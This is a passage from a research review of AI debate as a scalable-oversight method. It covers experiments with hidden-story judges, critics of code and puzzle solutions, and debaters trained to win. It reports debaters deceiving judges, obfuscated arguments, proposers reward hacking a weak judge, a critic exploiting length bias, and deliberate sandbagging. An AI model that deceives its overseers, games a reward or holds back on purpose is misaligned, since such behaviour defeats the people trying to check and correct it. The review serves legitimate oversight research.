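These percentages are consistent with only 25 wrong consultancies and 24 wrong debates, so the 4% of wrong debates that were hard to follow would be a single debate.

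In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never saw the decisive evidence. Debate largely deals with this problem of concealed evidence by adding a second person who has read the story. In debates, the most common failure was that this second person did not use the available evidence. Michael and colleagues think more skilled debaters would make that mistake less often, although dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. It is easier to keep judges from stopping too early, by requiring another round after the opening speeches or after the judge changes their mind. The researchers had no category for an honest debater who looked for a flaw in the opponent's argument and could not find it.

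### What the study's authors said it left open

Michael and colleagues list five limitations:

- The questions were about short science fiction stories. Debate might work differently on harder questions, on questions that draw on far more specialist knowledge, or on political and ethical disputes.
- The judges started without strong opinions, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome prejudice or confirmation bias.
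- The study used a "limited notion of expertise gap", in which debaters had privileged access to a text. The authors were unsure how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.
- Debate may not bring out everything the debaters know. On some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to make sense of, ending in stalemate. The authors hope that judges would then report that they were unsure, but this requires better calibration than their judges showed at high confidence.
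- Dishonest debaters may have overlooked strategies that would have beaten any honest opponent, or given up too soon. The transcripts can't easily reveal this, because a reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the honest debater could have answered it.

The paper's open problems for later research include knowledge that a few quotations cannot convey, such as an expert's intuition formed from thousands of cases. By contrast, a small part of the story was usually enough to settle the questions in the paper's own experiments, once somebody had found it.

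### Language models on both sides of the bench

GPT-4's poor results left it unclear whether language models could debate usefully at all. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried again with better-prepared models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. It wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second copy of the model, which could not see the story, chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Consultants had 300 words, so the judge would read about the same amount under both procedures.

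The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo and people as judges, and both kinds of judge also answered with no help at all.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge scored 92.5% when given the story, so debate closed more than half the gap between guessing and reading. One-sided evidence barely helped the model judge, which tended to go along with whatever the consultant said. The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions, while the unaided figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. That unaided 60% also shows that some correct answers sound right even to a person who knows nothing about the story. This matters for the New York results because the experimenters there did not measure unaided accuracy.

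A simple program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so judges could rely on the ones it verified. Debaters put special quotation marks around anything they claimed to be quoting. The program searched the story for exactly the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled the quotation as verified if it found them and unverified if it didn't. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, but the model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

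This check confirms that certain words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean. The misleading line in the debate about Pashkov was a genuine quotation. Still, the design would fail without a check of this kind. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who had never seen the real one couldn't tell. They limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can offer evidence that the judge can verify.

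The researchers also tested how much the quotations contributed, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Compared with debates that included both arguments and quotations, accuracy was lower with arguments alone and higher with quotations alone. Explanations in the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers still kept these explanations in the main experiment because people find them easier to read and they are closer to how people ordinarily use language models.

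### More persuasive debaters

To study what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models, varying the number of drafts and whether another model criticised the drafts first. They then ran a tournament and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A debater's rating depends only on how often it persuades the judge, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

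Every model was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. In debates between two copies of the same model, judges were therefore more accurate when the model had a higher rating. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive, because selecting for persuasion improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argued well for the truth and had more room to improve at deceiving.

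The debate result supports the hope that training debaters to win would also make them more truthful, though the authors call it weak evidence about what perfect play would look like. In these experiments, they selected among the debaters' drafts and did not train the debaters. Higher-rated debaters used more and longer verified quotations. When the text is hidden, persuading the judge probably depends partly on finding the right passage, and the story usually contains better passages for the correct answer. Persuasive skill might not favour the truth as reliably in tasks where there is nothing to look up.

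Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. Khan and colleagues tried two weaker models with human judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two had very different ratings from model judges, but human judges were similarly accurate with both, so people and models evidently find different things persuasive.

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Extra rounds did not help the model judges either. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after six rounds as after one, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got noticeably worse after two.

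The human judges' mistakes resembled those in the New York study. The judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often missing a passage that plainly showed the correct answer or disproved a claim by the opponent. In 26%, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and 9% were confusing even to an attentive judge. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence. Khan and colleagues concluded that the models' debating limited accuracy more than the people's judging did. They also state that their strong and weak participants differed only in access to information.

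### When the judge could look at the story

Two earlier experiments with QuALITY had found no benefit from debate. Their judges were short of time but could see the story.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read stories in full and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the right or the wrong answer, each supported by one to three quotations. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, could read the question for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the entire story, the two arguments and the quotations. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story. When the time ran out, they had another 30 seconds to decide on an answer.

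On other questions, the same judges saw either the story and quotations without the arguments, or only the story. They were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. Adding arguments gave no clear benefit. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers noted that each writer had worked alone, so neither argument answered the other, and that debate might need rebuttals to work.

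In the follow-up to the single-turn experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers wrote a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a group that had done a trial run. They judged each question twice, before and after seeing the rebuttals, and had up to five minutes each time with the story available. The limit was 90 seconds only in the single-turn experiment, although Michael and colleagues give that figure for both.

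After the rebuttals, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, and judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Under a different payment scheme, which rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average. They noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement, which may make reading comprehension a difficult subject for debate.

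Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why their own debates went better. Their debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie, and their judges could ask questions. The researchers also suspect that a judge who can skim the story pays less attention to the debate. This last reason probably explains much of the difference, because debaters have little to add if the judge can already search the story using the best quotations from both sides as a guide.

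The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether adding arguments to quotations chosen by both sides helps judges. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one who may be lying, and never gave judges both sides' quotations alone. Khan and colleagues did this with a model judge, which did better without the arguments, broadly as Parrish and colleagues had found with people. So the results conflict less than the titles suggest. Judges benefited from well-chosen passages in all the experiments, and the gains were larger when the story was hidden, partly because the judge had no other way to get those passages.

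### Why researchers hid the text

Before hiding stories from the judge, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from standard tests, with all the copies given the same information. Debate beat simpler prompting methods on only one of ten tests. They also had Claude 2, a weaker model, judge debates between copies of GPT-4, and it did no better than when it answered alone.

Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments for that study, later described these attempts in reply to a critic who thought a hidden passage was too narrow a test. Judges weaker than GPT-4 "didn't get anywhere". When GPT-4 judged itself, the transcript mostly added noise on questions GPT-4 could already answer. On questions it couldn't answer, the debaters didn't know enough to make a good case. Valentine did not consider this strong evidence against debate without a hidden text. The team had tried for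 only a few weeks before moving to QuALITY, and had not trained the models.

Hiding the story solved several practical problems. A judge who has never seen the story must use the debate. The experimenters could also use the best available model as judge and still have a judge who knew less than the debaters, which was important when only the best models could follow a debate. A long story also contains plenty of material that seems to support the wrong answer, whereas on other tests, models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a falsehood, and changing their instructions didn't stop this.

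These are good reasons for choosing a workable experiment, but they also mean researchers settled on hidden texts partly because debate worked with them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a more recent paper, still reports in its abstract that debate often has no effect when nothing is hidden from the judge.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still hides QuALITY stories from the judge. Its rationale is that this forces the judge to decide based on the quality of the arguments and makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. The tests with and without quotations cast some doubt on that, since they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which passages the debaters find. Carro and colleagues remark that researchers like QuALITY because it creates a convincing gap between debaters and judge, even though its reading task "is not particularly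 complex".

In his reply, Valentine called hidden information "a pretty good setup for this now". He wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates between copies of its successor, GPT-5, with the same information available to everyone. He wrote that he would think less of debate if these debates did not improve GPT-4's answers on tasks where GPT-5 was much better.

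## What happens when the judge sees everything but is less able

If hiding a text from the judge is a good substitute for lesser ability, debate should help a weaker judge who can read everything about as much as it helps a judge who can't see the text. In several experiments, the weaker judge could read everything, and in most of them debate helped much less, or not at all.

The standard for success is also higher in these experiments. When the judge can't see a story, debate succeeds if it brings the judge part of the way to the high accuracy that reading the story would give. A judge who already has all the material can read it, so debate must make the judge more accurate than reading alone does. People supervising a more capable system will often be in this position, with the material in front of them but no reliable way to assess it.

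### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave the judge two answers to choose from for each question. In the main experiments, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, debated for three rounds. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

Three of the tasks hide an article from the judge. These are a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, QuALITY, and a version of GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions. In five others the judge sees everything the debaters see. These are GPQA without an article, general exam questions, questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, school mathematics problems with two computer programs as the possible answers, and logic puzzles. The ninth task uses college-level questions with images, which the judge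 can also see.

The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

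Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. They think Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters when it has the same information. They conclude that debate has little or no benefit when the judge can see everything. On the questions with images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, the difference was not significant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises the study as showing no significant gain over asking the weak judge directly, which omits the modest gain for GPT-3.5.

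Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks with nothing hidden, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. With hidden articles, judges in these cases were more accurate after hearing a consultant than after a debate. The model chose correctly on 88% of these questions, so a judge who trusted it would do well. When the model chose wrongly, judges usually accepted the consultant's answer, but they caught far more of the mistakes when an opponent argued back. Debate also led them to reject more correct answers.

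Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference on any type of task. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, though they note that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate mainly when there was an article to quote. On the other text tasks, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge without the article depends more on what the debaters tell it.

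They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer with no text hidden from it. Twelve were about logic puzzles, which give statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion follows. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this.

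The other 12 debates were about popular misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a convenient interpretation. The honest debater argued poorly in two, and the judge was inattentive in another two. One error came from the judge's faulty logic, and one came from a question that was impossible to settle without outside information.

### GPQA with and without an explanation

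The tasks in these comparisons cover different subjects, which may explain part of the difference between tasks with and without an article. A better test would keep the questions the same and change only what the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues come closest with GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. In one version, everyone sees only the question and the two answers. In the other, the debaters also read an expert's explanation of the correct answer and can quote from it, but the judge can't see it.

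Kenton and colleagues included both versions so that they could be compared directly, but they reported the accuracy on each only in a bar chart, and their significance tests combine all tasks of the same type. The paper therefore gives no exact estimate of how much more debate helps when there is an explanation to hide.

Exact figures would still be hard to interpret, because the explanation changes what the debaters know. It gives both debaters the answer, which they may otherwise be unsure of, and lets the honest debater quote an expert who agrees. Khan and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4 knew too little to argue persuasively about GPQA without the explanation. If debate helps more with the explanation, that may be because the debaters are better informed.

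A proper matched pair would give the debaters the same text in both conditions and show it to the judge in only one. GPQA's explanations wouldn't work, because a judge who read one would have the answer. The text would have to be something a judge could read in full and still get wrong, such as a long technical argument.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates about programming tasks and visual puzzles. The debaters and the judge could all see the problems, and the judge was a smaller model from the same family as the debaters. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges were at least as accurate when they saw the proposed answers without any speeches.

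Debate did most harm when two debaters each proposed a solution and both were wrong. In one set of programming debates, the judge judged 11% of these cases correctly, compared with 62% when the two models defended their solutions without responding to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They think the judge was limited by its ability, and that more information would not have helped.

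Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal got better results in their next experiment, which used a different set of models. They summarise it in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and report it in full in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. The weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy comparison has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, so this consultancy is a fairer baseline than the one in most hidden-text experiments.

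The problems came from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every solution.

The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 80%. F1 combines two measures for a given label: the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right, and the share of the cases deserving the label that the judge finds. For the label "correct", this judge's F1 is

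$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.89.$$

For "incorrect" it is zero, because the judge never finds a wrong solution. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.44.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
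| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, mostly because the judge did better under consultancy. The original instructions had encouraged scepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions without catching many more wrong ones. Gains across the three successful pairs therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

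In those three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct solutions that they rejected. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong solutions the more important error to prevent, because a judge that rewards wrong solutions trains a model to produce them.

### When the critic helps

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw the problem and solution but no speeches. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was better by only 0.7 points. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for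 success.

The judge also had to check the critic's objection for itself. The researchers read samples of the judges' reasoning and counted how often a correct verdict included independent checking. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise what the critic had said. The other three did their own checking in at least 88% of correct verdicts in both consultancy and debate.

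One programming task shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single root, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible total for a tree with $n$ points is $2n - 1$, which occurs when all the other points connect directly to the root. The proposer's program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$.

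Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the true minimum total and gave a case where the program fails. For example, with three points and a requested total of three, the program would go ahead even though the smallest possible total is five. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, traced a similar case and rejected the program.

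In another debate, between the gpt-oss models, the program was right for every input except zero, and the critic correctly objected that it failed there. The judge drew up a table of checks that gave the program a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection. The program had no such rule and would have printed 4.

Speeches after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. When the researchers removed them for the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. They suggest that a single independent critique can replace a full debate with less computation, at least for models that have not been trained to debate. In these programs and puzzles, one objection was usually enough to show the judge what to check, without the repeated narrowing that the 2018 theory depends on.

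Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability. The tasks also have answers that a program can check, and Elasky and colleagues don't yet know whether a critic would help with something like a research proposal.

### Lay judges and expert subjects

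Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair.

Like Kenton and colleagues, they wanted debaters who were more able than the judges in several ways at once, so they gave the debaters no private text. They also wanted judges who already had some opinion, which nobody has about a story they haven't read. Before the debate, each judge chose between a true and a false general claim, for instance about whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then between the two specific statements.

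Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments. The main result comes from 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became considerably more confident.

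These results are encouraging, but the debate group improved from a score worse than chance, and guessing could also produce its final score of 53 correct answers out of 92. It finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups this size.

In two other experiments, people read a debate before discussing it with others. After reading, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose in all three groups, which makes a modest benefit more plausible than the first group's result alone would.

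Combining several judges' answers seemed to help. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and gave more weight to confident votes. The groups were 45.8% accurate based on their answers before the debate and 65.3% accurate based on their answers after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change just short of statistical significance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

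The researchers also told the judge models to adopt either the true or the false general claim, to imitate people with prior beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but slightly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when it had been given the false claim. Because the researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, some of these differences may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

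Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. The human results don't fit this idea well, since people were presumably furthest from the debaters in ability and still benefited from debate. Carro and colleagues call the idea tentative and note that people and models differ in more than ability.

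Even without a private text, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one debater told the judge that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. This gave a judge who had never heard of Concorde a decisive fact, much as a good quotation does for a QuALITY judge. But the judge could not verify it, because participants were not allowed to look anything up. The questions were hard because they required specialist knowledge, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that answering them involved little multi-step reasoning.

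### Delivering evidence or helping to check it

Debate can give a judge evidence the judge doesn't have, such as a passage from a hidden story. It can also help a judge check material the judge already has, as the critic did with the faulty tree program. The judge could have found that mistake alone but didn't know where to look. Hidden-text experiments have mostly measured the first kind of help.

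In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, every judge, even a weak model, did better by reading the article than by following a debate about it. The model judge used by Khan and colleagues was most accurate when it saw only quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered the researchers' survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

Kenton and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about QuALITY. Since extra rounds didn't help in Khan and colleagues' debates, the opening speeches may already contain enough to settle the question. Pointing out flaws in the opponent's answer, which is central to how debate is supposed to work, may then give no advantage. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that people supervising advanced AI would have a tool for verifying quotations.

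Carro and colleagues argue that their model judges gained so little from debate because the facts the judges needed, unlike the contents of a hidden story, were probably already in their training data.

Another possible explanation is that current models don't know how to judge debates. Developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours direct answering in their comparisons. If they are right, debate could help judges who see all the material, once they have learned to use it. The dismissed objection about zero fits this explanation, as do the logic puzzles where the judge ignored a flaw the honest debater had found.

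There is some evidence that training improves judges. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates labelled with the correct answers, and it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger judge. Training it on people's written reasons for their verdicts did not help. But the judge couldn't see the QuALITY stories being debated, so the result doesn't show that training would help a judge that sees everything.

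Simpler remedies have not worked well. Kenton and colleagues gave judges six example debates and saw no significant improvement. Asking judges to reason step by step made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The need for evidence explains why debate helps so much when the text is hidden, and researchers have tested this explanation fairly directly by separating quotations from arguments. Poor judging helps explain why the gains are small or absent when nothing is hidden, but the support for it is less direct. It also can't explain every failure, because in the two pairs where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, even a perfectly trained judge would have had little to learn from the critic.

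Debate's success in an experiment that hides a text from the judge is therefore weak evidence that it would help a less able judge who can see everything. Experiments that hide nothing are closer to the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a critic has to show the judge where an argument fails. They still depend on the critic being able to find the flaw.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* discusses obfuscated arguments only briefly. It says the concern does not directly apply to its experiment, because the theoretical analysis assumes a different debate structure and particular computational limits. The critics in the experiment did miss flaws, and most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. But each critic took its position once, before any speeches, so it might have found some of those flaws with a longer search.

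## What changes when debaters are trained to win

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers told models to debate but did not train them to win. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and a debater that has played thousands of rounds for a reward may argue very differently from one simply following instructions. A few groups have now trained debaters this way.

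### Why prompted debaters may never find obfuscation

An obfuscated argument takes planning, because a dishonest debater following Barnes and Christiano's recipe has to choose subclaims that the opponent can't assess at each level of the argument. A model that is only prompted to be persuasive writes the kind of argument that its earlier training makes likely. It gets no reward for trying many obfuscated structures and keeping the ones the opponent can't rebut. Khan and colleagues added some pressure to win by picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts, but this can select only from what the model already writes fairly often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that untrained critics helped some weaker judges, but it didn't study the effects of training.

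Honesty training may also make models poor liars, as GPT-4 was in the New York study. Carro and colleagues worried that their two debaters would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each side to stay consistent with a broader true or false claim.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It is a Google DeepMind study whose first author also led the nine-task comparison. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to solve mathematics problems incorrectly, hiding a single subtle error that could withstand an opponent's scrutiny. Early in training, the model did this clumsily. It gave answers that its own working did not support, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. In one solution, it ruled out every case it had considered but still answered 1,024, and the judge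 noticed this.

If the dishonest side argues this badly, an honest win is weak evidence of how debate would fare against a capable liar. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Training pushes them to do so, but it can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries at least occasionally, and Brown, Kirch and colleagues have set out to build debaters that persistently hold back on certain topics.

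### Training on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make judges more accurate. Work at Anthropic, published in 2023, had found no significant gain.

Arnesen and colleagues used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned to imitate debates from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers trained it on human verdicts from the same studies because the untrained version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time.

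Each debater made two speeches. At each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one. The reward $r$ for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that debater's answer. Training then adjusted the model towards preferring speech $a$ to speech $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

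For example, if one speech led to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target was about 80%. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

During training, the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points ($p < 10^{-6}$). Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

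To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy.

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Both sides, each able to answer the other | 77% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides, neither able to see the other's speeches | 75% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |

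Letting the debaters answer each other added only two points. Single-round debates, which allowed no rebuttals, gave equally accurate verdicts. Refutations hardly affected the judge, so a dishonest debater in this experiment had little to gain from an argument that its opponent could not refute. The dishonest debater also had only two speeches, and its opponent had read the same story.

Arnesen and colleagues accept that stronger models might still discover obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since trained models on long texts using prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to avoid obfuscation.

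### Mathematics problems with nothing hidden

Two training experiments from 2026 used mathematics problems, which the judge can read in full. A proposer writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. Training rewards the proposer when the judge accepts the solution and the critic when the judge rejects it. The experimenters know the correct answers but use them only to measure the results.

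One of these experiments, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own, used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as the debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. It ended higher than when the proposer was trained with the judge but no critic, and lower than when it was trained on the true answers.

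The judge's agreement with the true answers, however, fell sharply after about 50 training steps in the version with the most turns, mainly because the judge started to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to argue forcefully against solutions whether or not they were wrong. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was another copy of Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence is preliminary.

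A proposer can improve under a bad judge as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer is still twice as likely to win with a correct solution as with a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. An argument of that length has little room for dozens of steps.

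### A critic that wins too easily

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. It judged each debate eight times. If it sided with the proposer six of those times, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

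| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

The gain of two percentage points is small. The difference after accuracy peaked matters more, because in real use nobody would have the true answers needed to tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

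The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

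These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy would then collapse during training. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse.

Even with the limits, the reward affected the debaters' behavior more than their instructions did. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it lost reward when the judge accepted a solution. The proposer instructed to be wrong learned to ignore that instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions.

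So when a model can solve the problem, a correct solution seems easier to defend than a disguised error. That is encouraging for debate, but it also means this kind of training gives a model little practice at obfuscation. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had more reason to learn obfuscation because they had to defend wrong answers half the time, but they had only short speeches about a short story in which to use it.

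### What the word limits leave out

The limits applied to critiques and, in debates that included one, to the proposer's rebuttal. They did not apply to the original solution or to the reasoning that both players wrote before each turn, which neither the judge nor the opponent could see. A proposer could therefore write a long solution with a flaw buried in it, and the critic could search that solution at length but had at most 150 words to explain what it had found.

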